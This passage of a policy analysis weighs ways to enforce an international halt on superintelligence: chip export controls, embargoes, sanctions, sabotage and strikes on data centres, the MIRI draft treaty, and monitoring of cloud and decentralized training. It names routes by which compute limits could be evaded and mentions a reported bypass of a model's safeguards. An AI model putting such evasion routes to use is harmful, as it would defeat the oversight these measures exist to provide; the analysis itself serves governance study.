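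Suppliers must do much of the checking. They have to ask foreign data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, so a supplier cannot simply avoid finding out. The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that starts serving restricted customers above the limit needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

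BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. It may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An international regime would need similar leverage over countries that chips pass through, even if those countries had no AI projects.

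American policy has also been inconsistent about which chips China may buy. The government blocked Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and in January 2026 began considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. Smuggling matters less if the United States keeps allowing legal sales to resume.

### Restricting a model instead of chips

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied export law to AI models themselves. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic cut off all users because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. It also argued that the reported method of bypassing its safeguards revealed only abilities that other public models already had, though it had an obvious interest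 in the matter.

Before the order, Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Since 2009, the department had published three opinions saying that using software over the internet is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Two weeks after the order, Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that it lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, after Anthropic promised to deal with security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 under government pressure the same month.

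This control worked far faster than the Megaspeed listing because a single company ran the models on computers it controlled and obeyed the order. The same order would have achieved little if the models had been available to download, since anyone could have kept a copy. The order also did not restrict training. An AI regime could use such orders to contain a dangerous model that a cooperative company had already built, but it would still need control over chips to stop an uncooperative developer from building one.

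### How a coalition would cut off supply

MIRI argues that a halt does not need every country to join if the coalition controls the supply chain. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control the known bottlenecks in chip production, including ASML's lithography machines (which print the circuits) and the three companies that dominate high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Outsiders could not buy the chips or the equipment to make them. Members would also monitor their own data centres to stop outsiders from renting chips there.

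The proposal would also bar members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching, equipping or otherwise helping banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Members would ban imports of AI services from outside the coalition so that companies there could not profit from avoiding the rules. To encourage countries to join, the coalition would offer them access to supervised computing and give poorer countries technical help. MIRI's draft provides for asset restrictions as well as sanctions.

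MIRI expects the outsiders' supply of chips to shrink as the chips wear out, but better algorithms could more than make up for the losses. Suppose an outsider has 100,000 chips of evenly spread ages, each lasting five years, so that it loses 20,000 a year. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the 80,000 chips left after one year could do as much as 240,000 could at the start. After three years, the remaining 40,000 could do the work of more than a million. The embargo would eventually succeed, since all the original chips would be gone after five years, but the outsider would become more dangerous first. MIRI's restrictions on research are partly meant to slow these gains in efficiency.

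A coalition could also start without either superpower. Middle powers would stop exporting AI hardware to outsiders and stop buying their AI services. If an outsider kept developing superintelligence, they would move to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have considerable leverage, because American companies also depend on their chipmaking machines, chips and memory. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and Washington could pressure each member separately. Members could help each other with lost trade by sharing the cost of retaliation, but this would not make up for losing American protection.

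Escalation gives the target several chances to stop, but it takes time. If the coalition tightened export controls on the first day and moved up one step every 60 days, the broad embargo would begin on day 120. A site with 100,000 H100s would have completed a 10^27 FLOP run three days earlier. The coalition would have to skip steps against a state that already had that many chips.

### China's own chip production

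Any plan to deny chips has a large gap if China does not take part. MIRI describes China's progress in replacing foreign suppliers as slow. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. That is a small number by world standards, but if each chip was about 80% as fast as an H100, a year's output could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in roughly 73 days.

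China's main obstacles to making AI chips are memory and lithography. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and ASML has never been allowed to ship its most advanced lithography machines there. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses older machines that have to print the finest layers in several passes, which raises costs and ruins more chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the more advanced type of machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and the people Reuters interviewed thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

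Huawei also got chips from outside China. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after researchers found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei AI processor. Under American rules, factories must now presume that an advanced design from an unapproved customer is a restricted AI chip, and the November rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

If China joined the coalition, inspectors could count chips as its factories made them. If it stayed out, the controls would delay it, probably by several years, but also give it a stronger reason to build a supply chain that nobody else could cut off. A regime that may need to deny chips to China therefore has to negotiate before Chinese factories catch up, because the threat of denial will be weaker afterwards.

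### How often sanctions change policy

Chip controls are meant to make a project impossible, whereas broader economic sanctions are meant to pressure a government into giving it up. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed, counts 70 of 204 cases since 1914 (34%) as at least partly successful. The rate depends on the sanctions' goal.

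| Goal | Cases | Share successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratisation | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 21% |

Making a government abandon a race for superintelligence would be a major change of policy, so the modest-goal rate is the wrong guide.

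Robert Pape disputed even the 34% in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). An earlier edition of the book had found 40 successes among 115 cases, and Pape accepted only five of them, a success rate of about 4%. Pape concluded that force had settled 18 of the others, the target had not given way in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were unclear. Kimberly Elliott, one of the book's original authors, replied that it had never claimed that sanctions succeed alone, only that they contribute. For an AI regime, Pape's stricter test is more useful for deciding whether sanctions can replace force, while the looser one suggests that they may still be worth adding to other pressure.

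Newer data are not much more encouraging. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Felbermayr and colleagues published in 2020, covers 729 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2016 and shows that their success rate rose until 1995 and then fell.

All these counts may underrate sanctions because they leave out governments that gave up a project for fear of being sanctioned. Nicholas Miller makes this argument about nuclear weapons programs in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). After American laws of the 1970s made sanctions a credible threat, countries that depended on the United States mostly did not pursue nuclear weapons. Those that did had the least to lose, so sanctions on them usually failed. A coalition could therefore expect sanctions to deter most countries that trade with its members, and to work worst against a state that had already decided to defy it.

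### North Korea

MIRI offers North Korea as an example of how the world can treat a state that pursues a forbidden technology. The example shows that sanctions can impoverish a country without stopping its programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Five days after the test, the UN Security Council banned sales of heavy weapons and luxury goods to the country. The Council did not ban North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles until 2017, the year of the country's sixth test.

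Those bans severely hurt North Korea's economy. Its exports fell by about 86% in 2018, according to South Korea's trade agency. But the government kept its weapons, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had assembled around 50 warheads. UN experts also investigated cyberattacks from 2017 to 2023 that they suspected had earned the government about $3 billion, enough to buy 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices if it could find a seller.

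Enforcing sanctions on North Korea depended heavily on China, which accounts for almost all of North Korea's legal trade and did not want its neighbour to collapse. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's expert panel, which ended the panel's work. Something similar happened later with Iran.

A similar delay would be worse with AI. North Korea needed almost four years from leaving the treaty to its first test, and the other powers still did not agree on severe sanctions in time. A state with 100,000 chips might need only four months. Once the chips are running, the state also needs little from abroad except spare parts, so even a complete embargo might not interrupt the work before it was finished.

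## Disabling a programme by sabotage or military force

If an embargo would be too slow, other states may try to disable the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that rival powers will do this whether or not they have agreed on rules. The MIRI draft treaty would permit it under certain conditions.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that each state's interest in survival gives it a reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project before it is finished. If the rival loses control of the system, every state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate or destroy the others. A government that expects sabotage, in turn, has less reason to begin such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

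The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because MAIM threatens action before the AI system exists, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never find out who was responsible.

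In this account, states begin with espionage and can move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres or power plants. The last step is a wider conflict, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think even strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary. They want governments to make the order of these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The standoff is meant to last only until states can verify each other's AI projects.

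### Force under a treaty

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a member take "Protective Actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement. The member must have credible evidence that the target is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. It may not use the article to take territory or change a government.

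The acting state must publish a statement, immediately or as soon as security permits, that explains its purpose, names the activities and assets it is targeting, and sets out the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended or that the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips. It can also stop if it decides for itself that the threat is over. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

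Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression. This promise matters most when it comes from the government being targeted, but a government that has already broken the agreement in order to build a superintelligence is unlikely to keep that promise.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit. They make it explicit because they think a clear threat deters better and written conditions make abuse harder. A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or permanently disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. After it left, members could still act against it if it pursued superintelligence.

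### What each step requires

| Step | Capacity needed | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage | Informants, access to the developer's communications, analysts who understand AI research | May not show how close the project is to success |
| Covert sabotage | The same access, and specialists who can disrupt work unnoticed | The developer can go back to an earlier saved copy |
| Open cyberattack | Cyber units that have prepared for the particular site | May reach only part of the hardware |
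| Seizing chips in transit | Customs officers, police or naval ships, and knowledge of the route | Does nothing about chips already installed |
| Air or missile strike | Exact locations, weapons that can get past air defences, plans to limit civilian deaths | Risks war, and misses copies elsewhere |
| Confirming the result | Satellites, informants and, ideally, inspectors | The target may expel inspectors |

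Large states already have most of these capabilities, so a multilateral regime could borrow them. Smaller members could contribute intelligence and seize shipments, but few could strike a well-defended site. Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 took eight bombers and six escort fighters. The American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 took more than 125 aircraft, including seven stealth bombers.

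Cyberattacks take time to prepare. Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and security researchers have found a version of it from 2007, at least two years before its best-known attack. A site with 100,000 H100s would need only 117 days to reach the illustrative danger level of 10^27 FLOP. States would therefore have to prepare attacks on data centres that were still complying with the agreement, which the owners would probably regard as a hostile act.

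Automated monitoring can help analysts find targets and check the damage, but it is a poor basis for deciding to attack. In the earlier example of 10,000 monitored sites, 99.8% of alarms were false. An air strike ordered on a false alarm cannot be undone, unlike a mistaken refusal to renew chip licences, which staff can reverse the same day.

Automation could instead reduce the need for force. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions joint off-switches as a way to make deterrence more stable. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters. They also suggest moving important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate them if their owner left the agreement. Either arrangement would need far less military capacity, but both governments would have to accept this vulnerability before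 any dispute began.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes before 2025

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The raid ended Iraq's most visible route to a bomb, and Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also turned a hesitant effort into a determined weapons programme, so that Israel faced a more dangerous project a few years later.

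The 1991 Gulf War showed how well Iraq had hidden its nuclear programme. When the bombing began, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*. UN and IAEA inspectors then dismantled the programme on the ground. They could do this because Iraq had lost the war and accepted inspections as a condition of the ceasefire.

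In December 1998, after Iraq had repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The inspectors had left just before the attack and did not return until November 2002. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Inspection and sanctions probably did more to keep Iraq disarmed than either bombing campaign.

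Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built together, avoided open war but did limited damage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that speaks for its author and not the whole institute, estimates that it affected about 11% of Iran's centrifuges. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. American officials told reporters that the operation had set Iran back 18 months to two years, though some outside experts doubted that it had caused much delay. If a similar attack disabled 11% of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s and the rest kept working, the 117-day training run would take about two weeks longer.

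### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants. According to a leaked early American assessment, this delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, but the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years.

The plants have stayed out of action for longer than the first of those estimates predicted. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council in 2026 that the agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at the damaged sites since the first attacks, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. But a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, also hit nuclear facilities, so the first campaign may not be the only reason the plants are still out of action.

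The bombing greatly reduced what outsiders know about the programme. Inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان*. By November 2026 the only site they had been able to visit recently was the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA still could not account for around 8,600 kilograms of low-enriched uranium or for Iran's highly enriched uranium, which would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

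Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Under Article XII, the coalition is supposed to certify that a project has stopped, but a government that has just been bombed may refuse to let inspectors in. The acting state would then have to either declare the threat over without good evidence or go on attacking.

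The second war also shows why a public statement of aims, as proposed in the MIRI draft, would be useful. President Trump said that he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, although the IAEA had seen no rebuilding. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave other reasons, including that Washington had to act before an Israeli strike led Iran to retaliate against the United States. A published statement would make such changes in justification easier to notice, though it could not prevent them.

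### Data centres hit in 2026

Iran retaliated in March 2026 with drone and missile attacks on Gulf states. Drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The buildings had guards, fences and cameras, which do not protect against drones.

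At first the disruption was fairly local, though it interrupted some banking services. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that one can take over from another. But in April, damage to a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, some by restoring backups.

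Such an outage would disrupt a dangerous AI project more than it disrupted most of Amazon's customers. A bank can rent ordinary computing capacity in another country, but a developer that needs 100,000 AI chips may not find them elsewhere. The outages lasted more than six months, longer than the 117 days such a site would need for the illustrative training run. Six months is not a reliable estimate of the delay, though, because a government in a hurry might make repairs much faster than a company waiting for a war to end.

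Large AI data centres are also easier to hit than the buildings damaged in the Gulf, and they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. At that price, a site with 100,000 H100s drawing 100 to 150 megawatts would cost $5 billion to $7.5 billion. Long-range attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Many states could therefore afford to disable an undefended site, but fewer could identify which site to hit.

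### What survives a strike

A trained model can survive the destruction of the data centre where it was trained. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that expected an attack would keep copies in several places, and its staff would still know how to continue the work.

The number of chips left then determines the delay. Suppose a strike destroys a site with 100,000 H100s on day 60 of a 117-day training run, and the developer has a recent copy of the model and 20,000 chips elsewhere. The remaining 57 days of work would take 285 days, so the strike would delay the developer by about seven and a half months. If the developer had no other chips, it would have to buy or make new ones. A strike is therefore much more useful when export controls stop the developer from replacing its losses. If the developer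 had already finished training a system that was dangerous to run, destroying the training site would be too late.

A government could also spread its chips over many sites in advance. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would be harder to find than one with 100,000, and an attacker that missed two would leave a fifth of the computing power intact. The sites would need fast connections to train one model efficiently, but developers are getting better at training models over slower ones.

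Burying a data centre protects it, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is impractical for the largest projects. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, adding chips later might be prohibitively difficult, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it afterwards.

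These obstacles may matter less as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, about 11,000 chips could do the work of 100,000 after two years. A site that small would need roughly 11 to 17 megawatts, far less than the giant installation that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang envisage. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the UAE is already considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings to protect a major AI project from Iranian attacks. The same construction would protect a forbidden project.

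### Whether the threat would deter

*Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to take the unwanted step without crossing a red line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The state must believe that its rival is able and willing to act. The threatened harm must exceed the possible gain, and the state's leaders must weigh harms against gains.

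The dispute is mostly about where to set the red line. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose acting when a rival starts using many AI systems to do AI research with no people involved. *Refining MAIM* objects that waiting until then could leave very little time to respond. AI also takes over research gradually, so a government could keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between full automation of research and superintelligence, and that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining what would qualify, and no one has tested the threat by taking down the US power grid. The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because few governments would gain much from blacking out the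 United States, whereas several want more capable AI.

Governments may also misjudge what a rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres reveal little about better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. A government could also make the opposite mistake and attack a country that is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons programmes that no longer existed. Each side might also strike early because it expects the other to do so.

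Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from racing to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is largely right, though a standing plan for sabotage makes a false alarm more dangerous. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections, which would reduce mistakes. *Refining MAIM* calls this circular, because the threat is supposed to secure inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry it out.

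A treaty avoids part of this problem. *Refining MAIM* recommends earlier and more visible red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres, and the MIRI draft has rules of this kind. However, a threat to bomb a country for passing 10^24 FLOP would be hard to believe, because a large site reaches that level within hours, when it is still far from real danger. Expelling inspectors from a large data centre would be a more credible trigger, because it is easy to see and, at a site with 100,000 chips, would leave other states several months to act.

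Even a credible threat may be too weak if sabotage only delays the project. Let V be what a government thinks success is worth, K the cost of the project and q the chance that sabotage stops it for good. If the government risks nothing else, it has a reason to continue as long as

(1 − q)V > K

If success were worth $10 trillion and the project cost $50 billion, sabotage would need a better than 99.5% chance of stopping the project to make its expected return negative. The record of attacks on nuclear programmes doesn't suggest that sabotage is that reliable. Cautious leaders might give up at a lower risk of failure, especially if they also feared a wider war. In the war games that the MIRI essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either. By the essay's own account, the sample of games is small.

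Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is worthwhile even against a government that refuses to stop. It makes the government spend money on protection, gives it a reason to choose less risky research methods and shows other governments how determined that government is. These benefits are real, but they only slow a race. That would not be enough for the MIRI draft, which calls for a halt that might have to last for decades.

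### Nuclear-armed violators

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed them. The United States and China, which lead in AI, both have them, so force is most dangerous against the countries most capable of breaking out of an agreement.

A conventional attack on a nuclear-armed state does not always lead to nuclear war. In 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other's territory. Both conflicts stayed conventional. Still, none of those attacks was meant to end a project that the target regarded as essential to its survival.

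Cyber sabotage is less provocative than bombing but can also escalate. The MAIM ladder includes cyberattacks on the power plants that supply data centres, which the target could see as the attack on critical infrastructure that the American generals had in mind. Agreeing in advance on what each step means would reduce the danger, though a government under attack might not trust the attacker to stop at that step.

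For these reasons, a regime cannot count on force against either of its two leading members. Chip licences and shared off-switches are a better choice for these two members because the key-holders can disable a site without attacking it. The target might still retaliate, but it would have agreed to the arrangement beforehand and nobody would have been killed.

### The law on the use of force

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Chapter VII lets the Security Council authorise force to deal with a threat to peace. A state can also consent to the use of force on its territory.

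Espionage and minor cyber sabotage may not count as uses of force, though they can break other rules. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats Stuxnet as a use of force because it physically destroyed machines, but its legal experts disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack.

Training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might appear later. Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Osirak, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

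Article XII asserts that the scale and speed of the threat may justify acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. This could happen, since the law of self-defence responds to what states do and accept. But a government looking for a pretext could make similar claims about many other technologies.

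For members, Article XII might work as advance consent to an attack. The African Union's founding treaty is a partial precedent because it lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. However, the Union's members make that decision together, while Article XII lets one state decide alone. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state can withdraw such consent just before an attack. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, states' obligations under the Charter override those under any other treaty, so Article XII could not permit an attack that the Charter forbids.

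A treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, so Article XII cannot make it lawful to strike a state that never joined. The attacker would still need a valid claim of self-defence or authorisation from the Security Council, and the same applies to a strike on a former member. The article could protect the attacker politically, however, because other members would have promised not to punish it.

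The Security Council can impose obligations on states outside the agreement. In 2004 it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to peace and required every state to keep such weapons from non-state groups. If the United States and China both supported an AI agreement, they could seek a similar resolution on superintelligence at the start, before anyone was accused. The resolution could also authorise force in defined circumstances, which would give the coalition a much firmer legal basis for acting against outsiders than Article XII does.

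## Non-state groups and scattered computing power

The Security Council's 2004 decision on weapons of mass destruction, Resolution 1540, is also the closest model for dealing with companies, criminal groups and individuals. Unlike a defiant state, these actors are subject to a government's authority. Police with a judge's order can search a building without the owner's consent, and courts can confiscate chips and send people to prison. The regime has no police or courts of its own, so it relies mostly on its members' capacity to act against such groups.

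To convict someone in a national court, prosecutors need a law that already banned the conduct when it took place, and evidence that a judge will accept. A suspicious power reading might justify a search warrant but would rarely be enough for a conviction. If the suspects are in several countries, those governments also have to share evidence and extradite people. Prosecutors can sometimes use ordinary criminal law when no specific ban applies, as when Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

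None of this works if the government is protecting the group. The other members then have to treat the case as a violation by that state, and use sanctions or force.

### How well Resolution 1540 has worked

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* forbids states to support any non-state group that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also orders them to pass and enforce laws against such attempts, guard the relevant materials and control exports. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it has bound every UN member from the start, without needing ratification.

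According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025), 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report on their measures, and 39 had written voluntary action plans.

Enforcement is much less even. By the end of 2015, African countries had on average carried out about a third of the required nuclear safeguards, compared with 43% in Asia and the Pacific and 83% in eastern Europe, according to City Press' *Africa fails nuclear compliance* (2016). The article attributes Africa's low rate to a lack of money and expertise. Those figures are old, and they may exaggerate the danger, since only five African countries had nuclear sites to protect. But gaps remain in Southeast Asia too, where only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed national export control laws, according to *1540er Issue #4*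 (2026), a newsletter from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Weak states can ask the 1540 Committee to find them a donor. By June 2025 it had 33 such requests from 24 states. It had also invited every UN member and 39 organisations to update their offers of help, but only two states and one organisation had done so. Much of the help that arrives is training. In February 2026, India and the UN ran a four-day course for just over 20 officials from nine countries. In April, more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions attended a German-funded meeting in Costa Rica to work on a national plan, continuing work from a workshop eight months earlier.

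The Committee itself is short of people. In March 2026 it had no chair, and three of its nine expert posts were empty, according to Security Council Report (2026), an independent organisation that follows the Council. In a British statement to the Council that month, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, MacNaughtan complained that "unwarranted objections" were keeping the experts away from outreach events. The Committee published its first technical guide to export controls more than 20 years after the resolution.

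A similar resolution on AI could therefore create legal duties everywhere within months, but countries would still need customs officers and prosecutors to carry them out. If each of the 193 UN members needed only ten people to register chips, license exports and investigate violations, the total would be 1,930, slightly more than the staff estimated earlier for monitoring 1,000 data centres remotely. An AI regime could start with the much smaller number of countries that host data centres or lie on smuggling routes. It would also do better to fund the training from its own budget than to wait for donors.

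### Four routes around the limits

The table lists the main ways in which a non-state group could get around the training limits in the MIRI draft.

| Route | What it takes | Main control | Who applies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small undeclared cluster | About $500,000 for 16 H100s | Chip registration, sales records, stings | National regulators, customs and police |
| Rented computers under a false name | Roughly $7,000 to $23,000 for 10^22 FLOP | Identity checks and a running total for each customer | Cloud providers, under national regulators |
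| Training spread over many sites | Up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP in public runs by the end of 2025 | Treating linked clusters as one, prosecuting organisers | Regulators and police in every country with a site |
| Adapting a released or stolen model | Hours on one chip for a small change | Guarding the model, then policing harmful use | Developers first, then police |

Small clusters are the most familiar problem for police, because chips are physical goods that someone has to buy, store and power. Their number makes them difficult to police, since the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for could make up more than 60,000 clusters of 16. A cluster that size would take two years to reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which gives police time to find it, although better algorithms will shorten that time.

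### Customer checks at cloud providers

Renting is much cheaper than buying. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 10^22 FLOP would cost about $7,000 on H100s running at full rated speed, or $23,000 at a more realistic 30% of that speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost $700,000 to $2.3 million. An individual could afford to cross the draft's monitoring threshold, and a criminal group could afford to break the ban, unless the cloud provider stopped them.

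The provider is well placed to do this because it controls the machines and can cut off a customer immediately. It has to establish who the customer is, who owns the customer's company, and how much computation the customer has used.

Other industries already run such checks on a large scale. The delivery company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told UN officials that it screens every shipment, customer and supplier, including against UN, American and European sanctions lists. Software makes this affordable, but screening against a list only catches people who are on it and use their real names. Cloud providers would also need to verify identity documents, look for accounts that share an owner or payment method, and watch for AI agents opening accounts without authorisation.

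Providers already measure computer use to bill customers, so they could detect large training jobs at little extra cost. Software would add up each customer's computation and flag anyone nearing a threshold without approval, or whose use suddenly changed. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers and the software flags 1% of them each year. At an hour per case, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, less than one employee's working year. Serious cases would take longer, and police would have to investigate them.

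A regulator would need records from every provider to notice a customer who divides a job among several of them. Together, those records would form a register of who uses large amounts of computing power, which would reveal companies' research plans and could help a repressive government find its critics. Recording only large customers and their total use, and deleting old entries, would limit the harm. Customers would lose much more privacy if providers also had to inspect their code, data or conversations with a model. Providers can enforce a limit on computation without reading any of these, but they may need to read some of them to find out whether someone is using a model to plan a crime.

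### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The companies are easy to identify, and their data centres are large. Community projects can include hundreds of sites in many countries, each too small to need registration.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the usual way of training. Developers have reduced the traffic between sites by letting each site work longer before sharing its updates and by compressing those updates. With these methods, three companies have trained models of 8 to 40 billion parameters over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest of these runs at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than the largest conventional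 runs. The MIRI draft would have required approval for all of these decentralized runs but would not have banned any of them.

That may already have changed, because such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If they kept growing at that rate in 2026, the largest would now be around 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ban threshold. In December 2025 the largest active network that Epoch found, Templar, was performing about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, equivalent to 900 H100s at full speed. At that speed it could reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 13 days but would need 35 years to reach 10^27, the illustrative danger level used earlier.

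Epoch AI expects networks of scattered computers to have trouble gathering enough chips to catch up with the frontier this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth around $30 billion, could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Training also becomes less efficient as sites are added. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the computation by a third, and a rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.

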